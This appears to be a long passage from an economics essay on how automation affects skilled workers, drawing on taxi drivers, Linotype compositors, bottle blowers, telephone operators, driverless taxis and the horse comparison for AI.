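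In cities with Uber, hourly earnings of drivers who worked for an employer fell by about 10 per cent relative to cities without it. When Berger and colleagues allowed each city to have its own long-run trend, the estimate dropped to about 8 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Hours worked by self-employed drivers, who included many Uber drivers, rose by almost half, but that estimate is extremely imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to nearly a tripling. Total hours worked by employed drivers showed no sign of falling.

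This fits the model's prediction of lower pay and easier entry, although the entry result is only suggestive. The study also does not follow individual drivers, so the employed drivers surveyed after Uber arrived may not be the same people who held those jobs before. Some of the earlier drivers may have left the trade or joined Uber.

The American results are weak evidence about satnav, because drivers could use it whether or not their city had Uber. Berger and colleagues compared cities in the same year, which removed the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once. The 10 per cent fall therefore reflects what Uber added where satnav was already available. Uber let people work as drivers without a taxi licence, which many cities limited in number, and its app matched drivers with passengers more efficiently. The study can't separate these two effects.

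London before Uber gives some idea of how satnav affected taxi drivers when entry to the trade was still restricted. Portable satnavs had been common for several years by 2013, yet the city still had 22,200 black cabs. Satnav alone had evidently not driven cabbies out of the trade while the law still required them to pass the Knowledge and passengers had no quick way to book a minicab. But it probably made Uber's growth much easier, because drivers new to London could provide a tolerable service from their first day.

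In the model, the entry requirement ends as soon as the task is automated, but a licensing body can keep the requirement long after the skill has lost its practical value. In medicine, if AI can diagnose complex conditions, nurses and physician assistants could do work now reserved for doctors, whose pay might fall. Autor and Thompson expect a similar dispute there, with doctors' professional bodies resisting the change.

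### Barnett's five conditions

A century before this model, the American economist Barnett (1926) studied the same problem in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*. He examined typesetting, stonecutting and glass-bottle making, where machines were replacing hand skills. He focused on what he called the displacement of skill, meaning the loss of the extra pay that a skill would have earned without the machine. Suppose a bottle blower earned $10 a week more than a labourer and expected to work for another 20 years. If a machine made his skill worthless, he would lose up to $10,400 in future pay, even if he found a labouring job the next day.

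Barnett identified five conditions that determine how much skill is lost:

1. How quickly employers introduce the machine.
2. How easily workers can move to other parts of the trade.
3. How far the machine lowers the price of the product and so increases demand.
4. How much labour the machine saves.
5. How useful the hand worker's skill is in working with the machine.

The Linotype met the last condition unusually well. Before it, a hand compositor picked metal letters one by one from a divided case, arranged them in lines, and put them back after printing. A Linotype operator typed the text on a keyboard, and the machine cast each line as a single piece of metal, which the printer melted down afterwards. The operator still had to read difficult copy, spell, punctuate and divide words correctly, and had to do all this faster than before. According to Barnett, everything a hand compositor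 knew remained useful except the position of the letters in the case.

### Why compositors kept their trade

In theory, the Linotype could replace most hand compositors. An operator could set as much type in an hour as a hand compositor could in four. Barnett calculated that the 7,500 machines working in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904 did the work of 36,000 hand compositors, after allowing for extra shifts and a shorter working day.

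Far fewer people lost their jobs. At 15 New York printing offices, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968 after 293 Linotypes arrived. That was a severe cut of 36 per cent, but fewer than two printers per machine, partly because the offices trained their own compositors as operators. After 1897, growing demand for printing more than made up for the labour the machines saved. Newspapers printed more pages, and book and job printers passed most of their savings on to customers.

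Barnett estimated that the operators earned about 20 per cent more per hour in 1904 than hand compositors had in 1891. They typically worked eight hours a day instead of ten, so their daily earnings were similar or slightly higher. The work was also steadier, though operators found the pace more tiring.

Many people credited the printers' union with keeping the machine work for printers, because it insisted that only fully trained printers operate the machines. An organiser for the American Federation of Labor told a government commission that typists would have been doing the work if the union had not prevented it. Barnett disagreed, noting that employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up, and that offices without a union also chose printers, as did employers in other countries. Women made up 5 per cent of the operators but 15 per cent of all printers, although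 employers usually paid them less.

The evidence that employers wanted compositors for their skill is persuasive, but the union also helped by giving them time to learn the machine. It negotiated lower pay rates for learners, called "learners' scales", so that employers could afford to train existing staff, and some branches bought or rented machines for members to practise on. It also kept apprentices off the machines for years, because they learned faster than the men whose jobs were at risk.

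Older compositors often lost their work even though the trade was growing. Many could not type fast enough, and years of setting plain text had left them unprepared for other branches of printing, where employers filled many vacancies with newcomers. Some moved to small towns where printers still set type by hand, and others left the trade.

### Why stonecutters and bottle blowers did not

The stone-planer, a machine that smoothed and shaped building stone, saved labour but didn't create enough new demand for stone to make up for the lost work. In 1915, each of the roughly 1,000 planers in the United States did the work of seven or eight stonecutters. The price of limestone in Chicago fell from $1.85 per cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913, but builders were turning to concrete and terracotta. Barnett estimated that the planer and other new tools had driven about half the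 stonecutters out of the trade by then.

Running a planer did not require a stonecutter's skill. Chicago contractors had labourers run the machines until 1896, when the stonecutters' union made them agree to use its members instead. In 1899 the union stopped the city's planers for about a year, but they later returned. Unlike the printers, the stonecutters were asking employers to pay for a skill the work did not require.

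Bottle making changed in two stages. In the first, semi-automatic machines made only wide-mouthed bottles, and the total number of bottle blowers kept rising. But many blowers who had made wide-mouthed bottles could not make other kinds well enough, or would not move to where the work was, so employers trained new blowers instead.

The automatic machine invented by Michael Owens went much further. It both drew molten glass from the furnace and shaped the bottle, the tasks that had made a blower valuable. Its capacity more than tripled in ten years, and it was gradually used for more kinds of bottle. Between 1905 and 1917, the number of skilled blowers and machine operators fell from 9,000 to 4,000.

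The machine's owners sold the right to make each kind of bottle to selected manufacturers, which slowed its spread considerably. Employers went on taking apprentices in most of those years, even though such a slow change should have let the trade shrink through retirement, as the horse-cab trade partly did. Barnett explains that a factory usually mechanised all its work of one kind at once, which left it with too many skilled workers while factories elsewhere still needed them. When those workers could not or would not move, new apprentices got the jobs, and might lose them to the machine a few years later.

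### What Barnett's conditions add to the model

Barnett's fifth condition is close to the central idea of the expertise model, and the Linotype supports it. The machine took over picking out letters and sorting them afterwards, but left printers the tasks that depended on their knowledge, and pay rose. Employment also rose, because demand was growing and employers could train more printers. The expertise model leaves out that possibility because it assumes the supply of expertise is fixed.

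The automatic bottle machine took over the expert tasks, so under the model pay should have fallen and the workforce should have grown. Instead, the number of workers fell from 9,000 to 4,000, although the count may omit unskilled people who tended the machines. The likely explanation is Barnett's fourth condition, the amount of labour saved. A machine that does the expert tasks can make a job easier to enter, but few people will enter it if the machine also leaves little work. The same thing happened to the telephone operators whom Autor and Thompson left out of some of their tests.

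The model leaves out how quickly change happens and how easily workers can move between jobs. It compares an economy before and after automation and assumes that everyone has already moved to the best job they can get. That is reasonable for studying an occupation's pay over several decades, but the transition may last most of an existing worker's career. Barnett's evidence suggests that age, location and narrow specialisation often kept existing workers from jobs that newcomers then took.

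### The end of hot-metal typesetting

Printers still needed compositors' skill after the Linotype arrived, but computers made it unnecessary. The Linotype and similar machines cast type from molten metal. From the 1960s, printers gradually replaced them with photographic and then computerised systems. Software could space lines and divide words, and journalists began typing their articles straight into the system, so newspapers no longer needed a second person to retype them. Writers could now do the compositor's job as part of their own, just as car owners had learned to do without chauffeurs.

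In 1974, the New York printers' union accepted automation at the New York Times and the Daily News in return for lifetime job guarantees for their existing printers. The Times produced its last hot-metal edition in July 1978. The printers covered by the guarantees kept their jobs even though their occupation disappeared.

Over about 90 years, pay and skill in typesetting changed as the model describes. One machine took over the simpler tasks and made the printer's knowledge more valuable, and later machines did the work that required that knowledge. An operator in 1904 had higher hourly pay and a shorter day, but could not tell from either how long the trade would last.

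## When the whole job is automated

A *bottleneck task* is one that the machine cannot yet do and that the product is worthless without, such as reading the copy at a Linotype. While a job includes such a task, better machines can raise the worker's pay. Once a machine can do that task too, the employer may no longer need the worker.

### Nine tasks in ten, and then the tenth

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and a worker does each at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The value of the product is the ten qualities multiplied together, so failing completely at one task makes the whole product worthless, just as a smooth, cheap taxi ride is worthless if it ends at the wrong address.

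The product is then worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The table shows what the employer gains if the worker learns to do one of the tasks perfectly, before and after a machine takes over the other nine.

| Who does the other nine tasks | Value with the last task at 0.9 | Value with the last task at 1.0 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worker, at 0.9 each | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.039 |
| A machine, at 0.99 each | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.091 |

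The same improvement is worth more than twice as much once the machine does the other nine tasks well, and the employer still gets nothing without a worker.

If the machine also learns the tenth task at 0.99, it can make a product worth 0.904 on its own. A worker who does that task at 0.9 would lower the value to 0.822, and even a perfect worker would raise it by only 0.009.

Workers can lose bargaining power before that point. If the machine can do the tenth task at only 0.85, the employer still prefers a worker who does it at 0.9, but can get 0.776 without one. If the worker walks out, the employer loses 0.046 instead of the whole 0.822.

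### The O-ring model of automation

The economist Michael Kremer introduced the idea of multiplying qualities in a 1993 theory named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. They add that the worker can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks and do them better, which they call the "focus" mechanism.

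The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model's assumptions:

1. Output is the quality of all n tasks multiplied together.
2. The worker has a fixed number of hours, h, to divide among the tasks.
3. The quality of a task is the hours spent on it times the worker's productivity, a, which is the same for every task.
4. The employer can rent a machine for any task at a price r, and the machine does it at a fixed quality θ.

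Before automation, the worker spends h/n hours on each task, so output is (ah/n)^n. If machines take k of the tasks, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours, and output becomes θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k). Output therefore rises if

θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k).

The first term, ah/n, is the quality the worker used to achieve, and the factor after it is less than 1, so a machine can raise output even if it is worse than the worker was. In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one task needs to be only 39 per cent as good as the worker was, while a machine that takes over nine needs to be 77 per cent as good.

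A smaller job makes the pattern easier to see. It has four tasks and an eight-hour day, and the worker's productivity is 1.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 2 | Output if machine quality is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 38 | 190 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8,000 |
| 4 | – | 16 | 10,000 |

A machine of quality 2 only matches the worker's original quality. It still quadruples output by taking two tasks, but if it takes all four, output falls back to 16. A machine of quality 10 produces the most when it does all four. Automating the last task raises output only if the machine's quality is above 8, the quality the worker reaches by spending the whole day on that task. If the wage is high enough, the employer might still replace the worker despite the lower output.

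The same example shows why employers may automate several tasks at once. With machine quality at 2, automating one task adds 22 units of output and automating a second adds 26. If each machine costs the equivalent of 23 units, one machine loses money but two together make a small profit. Gans and Goldfarb find that adoption can jump in this way even when machines improve smoothly.

They also conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when a job's tasks depend on one another, because the scores add up the tasks a machine could do. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans replies that the remaining job could be better. A lawyer, for example, might have more time for strategy. But lawyers might also have less to do, and clients might need fewer of them. As in earlier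 cases, much depends on demand.

The model probably exaggerates the benefit of focus. In the model, quality rises in proportion to time without limit, so eight hours on a task produce four times the quality of two. But a lawyer who has already read a contract carefully gains little from reading it all day. The model also treats the worker as equally good at everything, though someone whose strength was document review may be poor at strategy. And in many jobs, some tasks can go badly without ruining the others, so the qualities don't all multiply.

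Gans warns that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may contribute more while the employer has a better alternative. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes the same reversal for a whole economy. An extra worker becomes more valuable as output grows while some tasks need people, but is worth only the computing power saved if machines can do every task.

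### Jobs with few tasks

Imas argues that employers have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task for 200 workers who each earn $50,000. The employer still has to pay the workers if they have 19 other tasks, but saves the whole $10 million wage bill every year if the automated task was the only one they had left.

For that reason, Imas worries more about truck drivers than management consultants. Consultants score higher on exposure to language models, but their job combines seven or eight tasks that support one another, while the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks mostly do one task.

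The number of tasks in a job isn't always obvious. Besides driving, a truck driver may inspect the vehicle, secure the load and deal with customers. But these tasks may not save the job if someone at the depot can do them. Having many tasks also protects a job less if one AI system can learn several of them together.

A commenter on Imas's essay pointed out that employers might ignore a job until outside firms had automated all but its last task, then replace the workers very quickly. In that case, the workers would become more and more valuable before suddenly losing their value.

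### Lift operators and Bessen's count

Automation has rarely eliminated a whole occupation. According to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017), Bessen looked at what had happened to the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. Another 32, such as boarding-house keepers, disappeared because demand fell, and five, such as telegraph operators, because their technology became obsolete, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*.

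The count is less reassuring than it sounds because it excludes telegraph operators, who lost their work to new technology even though no machine took over sending telegrams. An occupation also counts as surviving however small it becomes, as telephone operators do.

Lift operators were unusual because they had few tasks, and automation left none that needed an operator. An operator asked passengers for their floor, started the lift, stopped it level with the landing, and worked the doors. Automatic controls took over moving the lift and working the doors, and passengers chose their floor by pressing a button. Some operators also greeted visitors or kept an eye on strangers, but a building could give that work to a doorman or do without it.

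Even so, people continued to operate lifts for decades after the job could be automated. Fox News dates the automatic lift to 1900 and says that Americans took another five decades to become comfortable with it.

### The switch to dial telephones

Telephone operators lost their work much more abruptly, one city at a time. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With a dial telephone, the caller turned the dial to send electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange. As with lifts, the customer did a small part of the work and the machine did the rest.

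Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied how automation affected telephone operators and the younger women who might have replaced them. In 1920, operators were about 2 per cent of all working women in the United States and 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, the telephone company, was the country's largest employer. It hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the study of later entrants concentrates on young, white, American-born women.

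AT&T began recommending automatic exchanges for large cities in 1917. Its local companies decided when to switch, and similar places could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dialling in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences to separate the effect of dialling from national trends. They found the switch dates in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,846 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They compared each place before and after its switch with places that had not switched, and allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

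The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but that work needed more experience. Women aged 16 to 25 from the group the study concentrates on made up 69 per cent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920, but only 28 per cent by 1940.

National totals hid much of this. The telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, but the number working switchboards for hotels, hospitals and other employers rose from 23,000 to 41,000. The total number of operators therefore fell by only about 5 per cent.

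### What happened to the operators

Women are hard to follow through old census records because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that members of the public had built on the website FamilySearch. They traced about 27,500 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in places that had kept manual exchanges.

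The table shows how the switch changed an operator's prospects ten years after the first census, in percentage points.

| Age at the first census | Chance of still being an operator in the telephone industry | Chance of having any job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16–20 | Down 5.0 | Down 2.8 |
| 21–25 | Down 8.3 | Down 3.2 |
| 26 and over | Down 12.0 | Down 7.5 |

The two smaller falls in the last column could be due to chance, but the fall for women over 25 is clear. Many young operators would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry. The older women were the most likely to have made a career of the job, so they had more to lose.

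Few operators moved up within the telephone business. The switch to dialling raised an operator's chance of having another job in the industry by only one percentage point, and hardly changed her chance of running a switchboard elsewhere. Operators who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those of comparable operators in cities without dialling. That figure is based on typical pay for each occupation, so it doesn't include any pay cuts within an occupation.

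A government survey from the time included 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and the other 27 had apparently done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time, and later earned less.

### What happened to the women who came later

Young women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of them who worked. They estimate an increase of 0.03 percentage points, while the operator jobs lost equalled 0.66 per cent of the group. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, but the best guess is that other work replaced nearly all of those jobs.

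Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5, with small gains in beauty parlours and office-machine jobs. Women in their early twenties often found secretarial jobs, which paid about as much as telephone work. Teenagers more often took waitressing jobs, which paid less.

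Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for this recovery:

- Wages might have fallen until employers hired more women. They found no sign of this, though their data can't rule out a change of 10 per cent.
- The women might have taken jobs from other groups. Their share of these other occupations did not rise, which suggests that they didn't.
- Dialling might have created other work for women in the telephone industry, but it did not do so to any measurable extent.
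- Better telephone service might have made other businesses grow. But dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, and telephone charges usually went up.
- Electricity or motor vehicles might have arrived at the same time, but the number of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not change when cities switched.

The remaining explanation is that employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have become operators. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which supports this view. Employment did fall after the switch, however, in cities where the Great Depression was most severe. The new jobs helped only because no machine could yet do them.

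### Why speed relative to a working life matters

The same machine led to very different outcomes for the operators and the women who came later. The younger women could choose another occupation before they had invested in operator work. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that workers with the least time to adjust and the most invested in the job suffered most.

The more slowly an occupation shrinks, the more of the decline retirement can absorb. Suppose people work for 40 years, an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every stage of their careers, and no newcomers join. Then 2.5 per cent of the original workers retire each year. If the occupation shrinks by half over 20 years, retirement accounts for the whole decline. If it shrinks by half in five years, only 12.5 per cent have retired, and another 37.5 per cent must find other work.

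The national change to dialling was slow, taking six decades. AT&T's network had 32 per cent of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and did not finish until 1978. But in Lawrence, the operators' exchange spent two or three years preparing, and then engineers moved the wires in a few minutes. The effect on a worker depends on how fast the change reaches her own employer and whether other employers nearby still need her.

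High turnover did less to limit layoffs than might be expected. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, and at that rate only about a fifth of the staff would remain after three years. But the company needed a fully staffed switchboard until the day of the changeover, so it had to keep replacing operators who left. The high average rate also did little to help older women, who were the least likely to leave by choice.

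### Taxis without drivers

Neither the motor cab nor, much later, satnav and Uber removed the need for someone to drive a taxi. Driverless taxis do.

The largest American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In September 2026 it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo has chosen London as one of its first cities abroad, but Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, described the September openings as coming before its international expansion.

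The cars are still concentrated in a few places. Bloomberg estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

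Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Based on the fleet estimates, each car completed roughly 24 rides a day. Nearly half the miles carried no passenger. London's taxis had a similar problem in 1911, when du Cros's figures implied that 40 per cent of their miles were empty.

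If a full-time driver completes 20 rides a day, Waymo's daily rides in California equal the work of about 2,500 drivers. That many drivers haven't necessarily lost their jobs, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home, and some drivers may have kept working for less. Researchers could measure the effect on earnings as Berger and colleagues did for Uber.

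### The work that remains around a driverless taxi

Driverless taxis still need people. Remote assistants help when a car can't handle a situation, such as an unusual road closure. Other workers clean, charge, and repair the cars, including their sensors.

These jobs are likely to be far fewer than the driving jobs they replace. Suppose 4,000 cars each work 20 hours a day. Driving them would take 10,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Suppose also that one remote assistant can look after 40 cars, and that each car needs two hours of cleaning, charging and repair a day. The assistants would work 250 shifts and the depot staff 1,000, or one shift for every eight that drivers would have worked. These assumptions are invented, but even if each car needed twice as much depot work, the total would be less than a quarter of the drivers' shifts.

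Much of the depot work isn't new, either, because cars with drivers also need cleaning and repairs. Many ride-hailing drivers clean and charge their cars themselves without pay, and the driverless company turns those chores into separate jobs.

The new jobs also need different skills from driving. Cleaning and plugging in cars take less training than driving safely in traffic. Repairing sensors takes more, so a driver would have to retrain as a technician. Remote assistance is closest to the old job, because it requires judgement about roads and traffic. But assistants don't have to live in the city where the car is, so a local driver may have to compete with people in places where wages are lower.

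Driverless taxis put drivers out of work but still need garage staff, whereas London's change from horse-drawn to motor cabs cost stable staff their jobs and kept the drivers.

### Why people may stay in the job longer than expected

Forecasts of driverless cars have often been too early. In *Who's Gonna Drive You Home?*, Robert Brunner (2026) recalls taking his youngest son to get a driving licence a few years before the pandemic and telling him that his generation would be the last to need one. In the mid-2010s, leaders of several car companies predicted full autonomy within a few years.

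Brunner, a business professor at the University of Illinois, attributes the delay to the last few per cent of driving situations, such as roadworks, bad weather and unpredictable people. A car without a driver must cope with all of them. The public and regulators hold machines to a higher standard than people, so a driverless car's accident can lead to an official investigation when a learner driver's would rarely make the news. Someone must also remain legally responsible.

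*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows how such risks can keep a person in a job that a machine could do more cheaply. In the paper's model, an employer adds the cost of risk to the direct cost of each option. The risks of AI include unreliable work, rule violations and damage to the employer's reputation. If a driver costs $30 an hour and a machine costs $18, the employer keeps the driver as long as the machine's risks cost over $12 an hour more than the driver's.

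This protects the driver only while the risk stays high. In the basic version of the model, the employer gives the whole task to whichever option is cheaper. If the cost of the extra risk falls from $13 to $11, the driver goes from doing all of the work to doing none. The model doesn't predict when that will happen, but it suggests that the change could be sudden even after a long delay.

Brunner expects office work to keep employing people longer than driving will, because an employer can get most of the benefit of AI while a person still checks the results. A taxi company gets much less from a car that drives itself nearly all the time, since it must still pay someone to sit in it. Office workers are therefore more likely to keep part of their job, though employers may need fewer people to check the work than they needed to do it.

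A delay helps the people already in the job. If driverless taxis take 15 years longer than expected to reach a city, more than a third of its drivers could retire in that time, assuming, as before, that careers last 40 years. But the city would still need drivers during those years and would probably recruit new ones, as the glass factories did with apprentices. Those recruits could lose their jobs when the driverless cars arrived.

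## The horse comparison and machines that can do any task

London's cabmen could stay in work partly because a motor car still needed a driver. The main objection to the taxi comparison is that workers have moved to higher-level tasks only where machines could not do those tasks. If a machine can do them too, workers have no higher-level work to move to.

A *general substitute* is a machine that can do all of a worker's current tasks and every task they could move to. People have never faced such a machine, but horses have, so those who fear one compare workers to horses.

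### Leontief, Brynjolfsson and McAfee, and Jones

The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1983 that machines would reduce the role of people in production, just as tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming. American unemployment had risen from one business cycle to the next and had just passed 10 per cent. It has mostly stayed well below that level since, and most economists came to treat the comparison as a failed prediction. But the computers of the 1980s were far from able to do every task that people do, so the failed prediction is weak evidence about the effects of machines that could.

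In their 2015 article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee accepted the horse's history as a warning but argued that people have defences that horses lacked. People can own machines and vote, and they often want to deal with other people.

In *Horses*, an essay of December 2025, Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that steadily improving machines overtake horses and people suddenly. Engines improved for about two centuries before they were good enough to replace horses. Jones describes a similar pattern at work. In 2024, Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80 per cent of the questions Jones used to get had stopped coming, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month.

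This is one employee's account of one task, and Jones says it was only part of the job. A move to higher-level work could look the same at this stage. Still, the figures weaken the argument that growing demand protects jobs. Colleagues asked more than seven times as many questions once answers were cheap and instant, but Claude answered nearly all the extra ones. If the other staff lost the same share of their questions as Jones did, people were answering about 800 a month, fewer than 3 in every 100.

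### What happened to the horses

The number of American horses kept growing despite most of the inventions that might have replaced them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways took over long-distance travel.

Canals helped horses because demand for transport was elastic. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to send far more goods. Railways destroyed the coach trade on the routes they served. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches fell from 29 a day to one within about three years. But railways also created new work for horses, because passengers and freight still had to reach the station. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

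The petrol engine took decades to take over the horse's work on farms, in cities and on the roads between them. Early tractors were enormous and could plough but not work among growing crops. In 1915 International Harvester, which made tractors, told farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The company's Farmall tractor of 1924 could cultivate growing crops, and rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

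| Year | Horses and mules in the United States | Change since 1920 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 21 million | – |
| 1920 | 25 million | – |
| 1950 | About 7.5 million | Down 70% |
| 1960 | 3 million | Down 88% |

Published percentages for the collapse differ, partly because writers start from different years and do not all count mules. The 1960 total, for example, was 88 per cent below the 1920 total but 86 per cent below the 1900 total. Jones's dates are a bigger problem, because the essay says that 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The 1950 total was only about 70 per cent below the peak, so the fall from 1930 can't have been larger than that. Jones hopes that people will get the two decades horses had, but horses had closer to four, about the length of a human career.

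The collapse was also gentler on individual horses than the totals suggest, because owners could breed fewer. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, and that federally inspected slaughterhouses killed 6 per cent of that number. The share rose later but stayed below half. An occupation can shrink in a similar way through retirement, but a fall in the number of jobs does not reduce the number of people who need one.

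### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Economists often answer the horse comparison with the principle of *comparative advantage*. Even if a machine is better at everything, people gain by doing the tasks where they trail the machine least. Joel Mokyr and two other economic historians argued in 2015 that most workers would therefore still have useful tasks no matter how capable computers and robots became.

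Suppose a person and a machine each have one hour, and an employer needs 6 invoices checked and as many reports as possible.

| | Reports per hour | Invoices per hour | Reports given up to check one invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Machine | 20 | 60 | 1/3 |

If the machine checks the invoices, it spends a tenth of its hour on them and writes 18 reports in the rest. The person writes one, for a total of 19. If the person checks the invoices, the machine can write 20 reports. The employer gets one more report by giving the person the invoices, even though the machine checks them ten times as fast.

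The person's pay is another matter. If the machine costs $10 an hour, it can check 6 invoices for $1, so no employer would pay a person more than $1 an hour to do it. Writing reports would earn at most 50 cents. In general, the most a person can earn at a task is

c × h/m,

where c is the hourly cost of the machine, h is what the person produces in an hour, and m is what the machine produces. If the machine's cost halves, so does the limit on pay.

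Pay could still be high if machines were scarce, because employers would bid up their hourly price. It could also be high if the machine did some task badly, which makes m small, or could not do it at all. Cheaper goods would also help workers, because each dollar of pay would buy more.

Horses benefited from that last effect. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made them cheaper to keep. But a horse also needed a stable, a vet and some of the farmer's time, and eventually its work was worth less than its upkeep. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something throughout their decline.

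### Whether new tasks will go to people

Automation has usually ended some tasks while other changes created new ones. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who call the creation of new work for people the "reinstatement effect".

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, machines take over simple tasks while new, more complex tasks replace the oldest ones. Suppose an economy uses 100 tasks, of which people do 60. Machines take over 10, which leaves people with 50. If 10 new tasks, all done by people, then replace 10 that machines were doing, people are back to 60. Workers as a group keep the same share of tasks as long as new tasks are added as fast as machines take over existing ones.

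The model assumes that people are better than machines at new tasks. That was reasonable when engineers had to design a machine for each task, since they could hardly begin before the task existed. But a machine that can do any task could take on a new one as soon as anyone thought of it. Horses also gained new tasks from the railways, and kept them until motor vehicles could do the same work.

Even without machines that can do any task, new work may not appear fast enough to replace the work that is lost. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues found that displacement had intensified over four decades and that new work had not always kept pace.

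### Ownership and choice

Unlike horses, people own the machines. But ownership protects only the owners' income, not their jobs. A truck driver with no shares in a driverless truck company gains from it only through taxes on its profits or cheaper goods.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's other reply is that people can choose to keep human workers. This is difficult because, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain, each firm decides for itself whether to automate, and most of the damage from its decision falls on other firms.

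Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and an AI system costs $30, so a firm saves $70 a day by replacing the worker. The worker recovers $30 of the lost pay from other sources, so their income falls by $70. If they used to spend half of their income on this industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share that loss, the firm that automated loses only $3.50.

Suppose also that each additional one per cent of jobs is harder to automate and adds $1 a day to the cost of replacing a worker. A firm deciding alone automates until that extra cost reaches $66.50 ($70 minus $3.50), which happens at 66.5 per cent of its jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35 and stop at 35 per cent. All ten would make higher profits at 35 per cent, but each would gain by automating more than it had agreed to.

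In the model, retraining reduces this problem but does not remove it. Universal basic income does not change the incentive to automate. A tax on each automated task, equal to the lost sales that the firm ignores, reduces automation to the level the firms would choose if they decided together.

For simplicity, the basic model assumes that wages are fixed and owners buy nothing from the industry, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they relax these assumptions. It disappears if displaced workers quickly find jobs that pay as well. Otherwise, people have a choice that horses lacked, but they would probably have to make it through government. A government might hesitate too, if it expected untaxed foreign firms to take the business.

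### Tabarrok's reasons why people differ from horses

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to think that AI will not do to people what engines did to horses.

The first is that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one of the first kind can replace the same number of the second kind in every task. An AI system that replaces 1,000 programmers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute for people, so people can specialise in the tasks where its lead is smallest. Tabarrok contrasts this with engines, which he says were about 100 times better than horses at everything.

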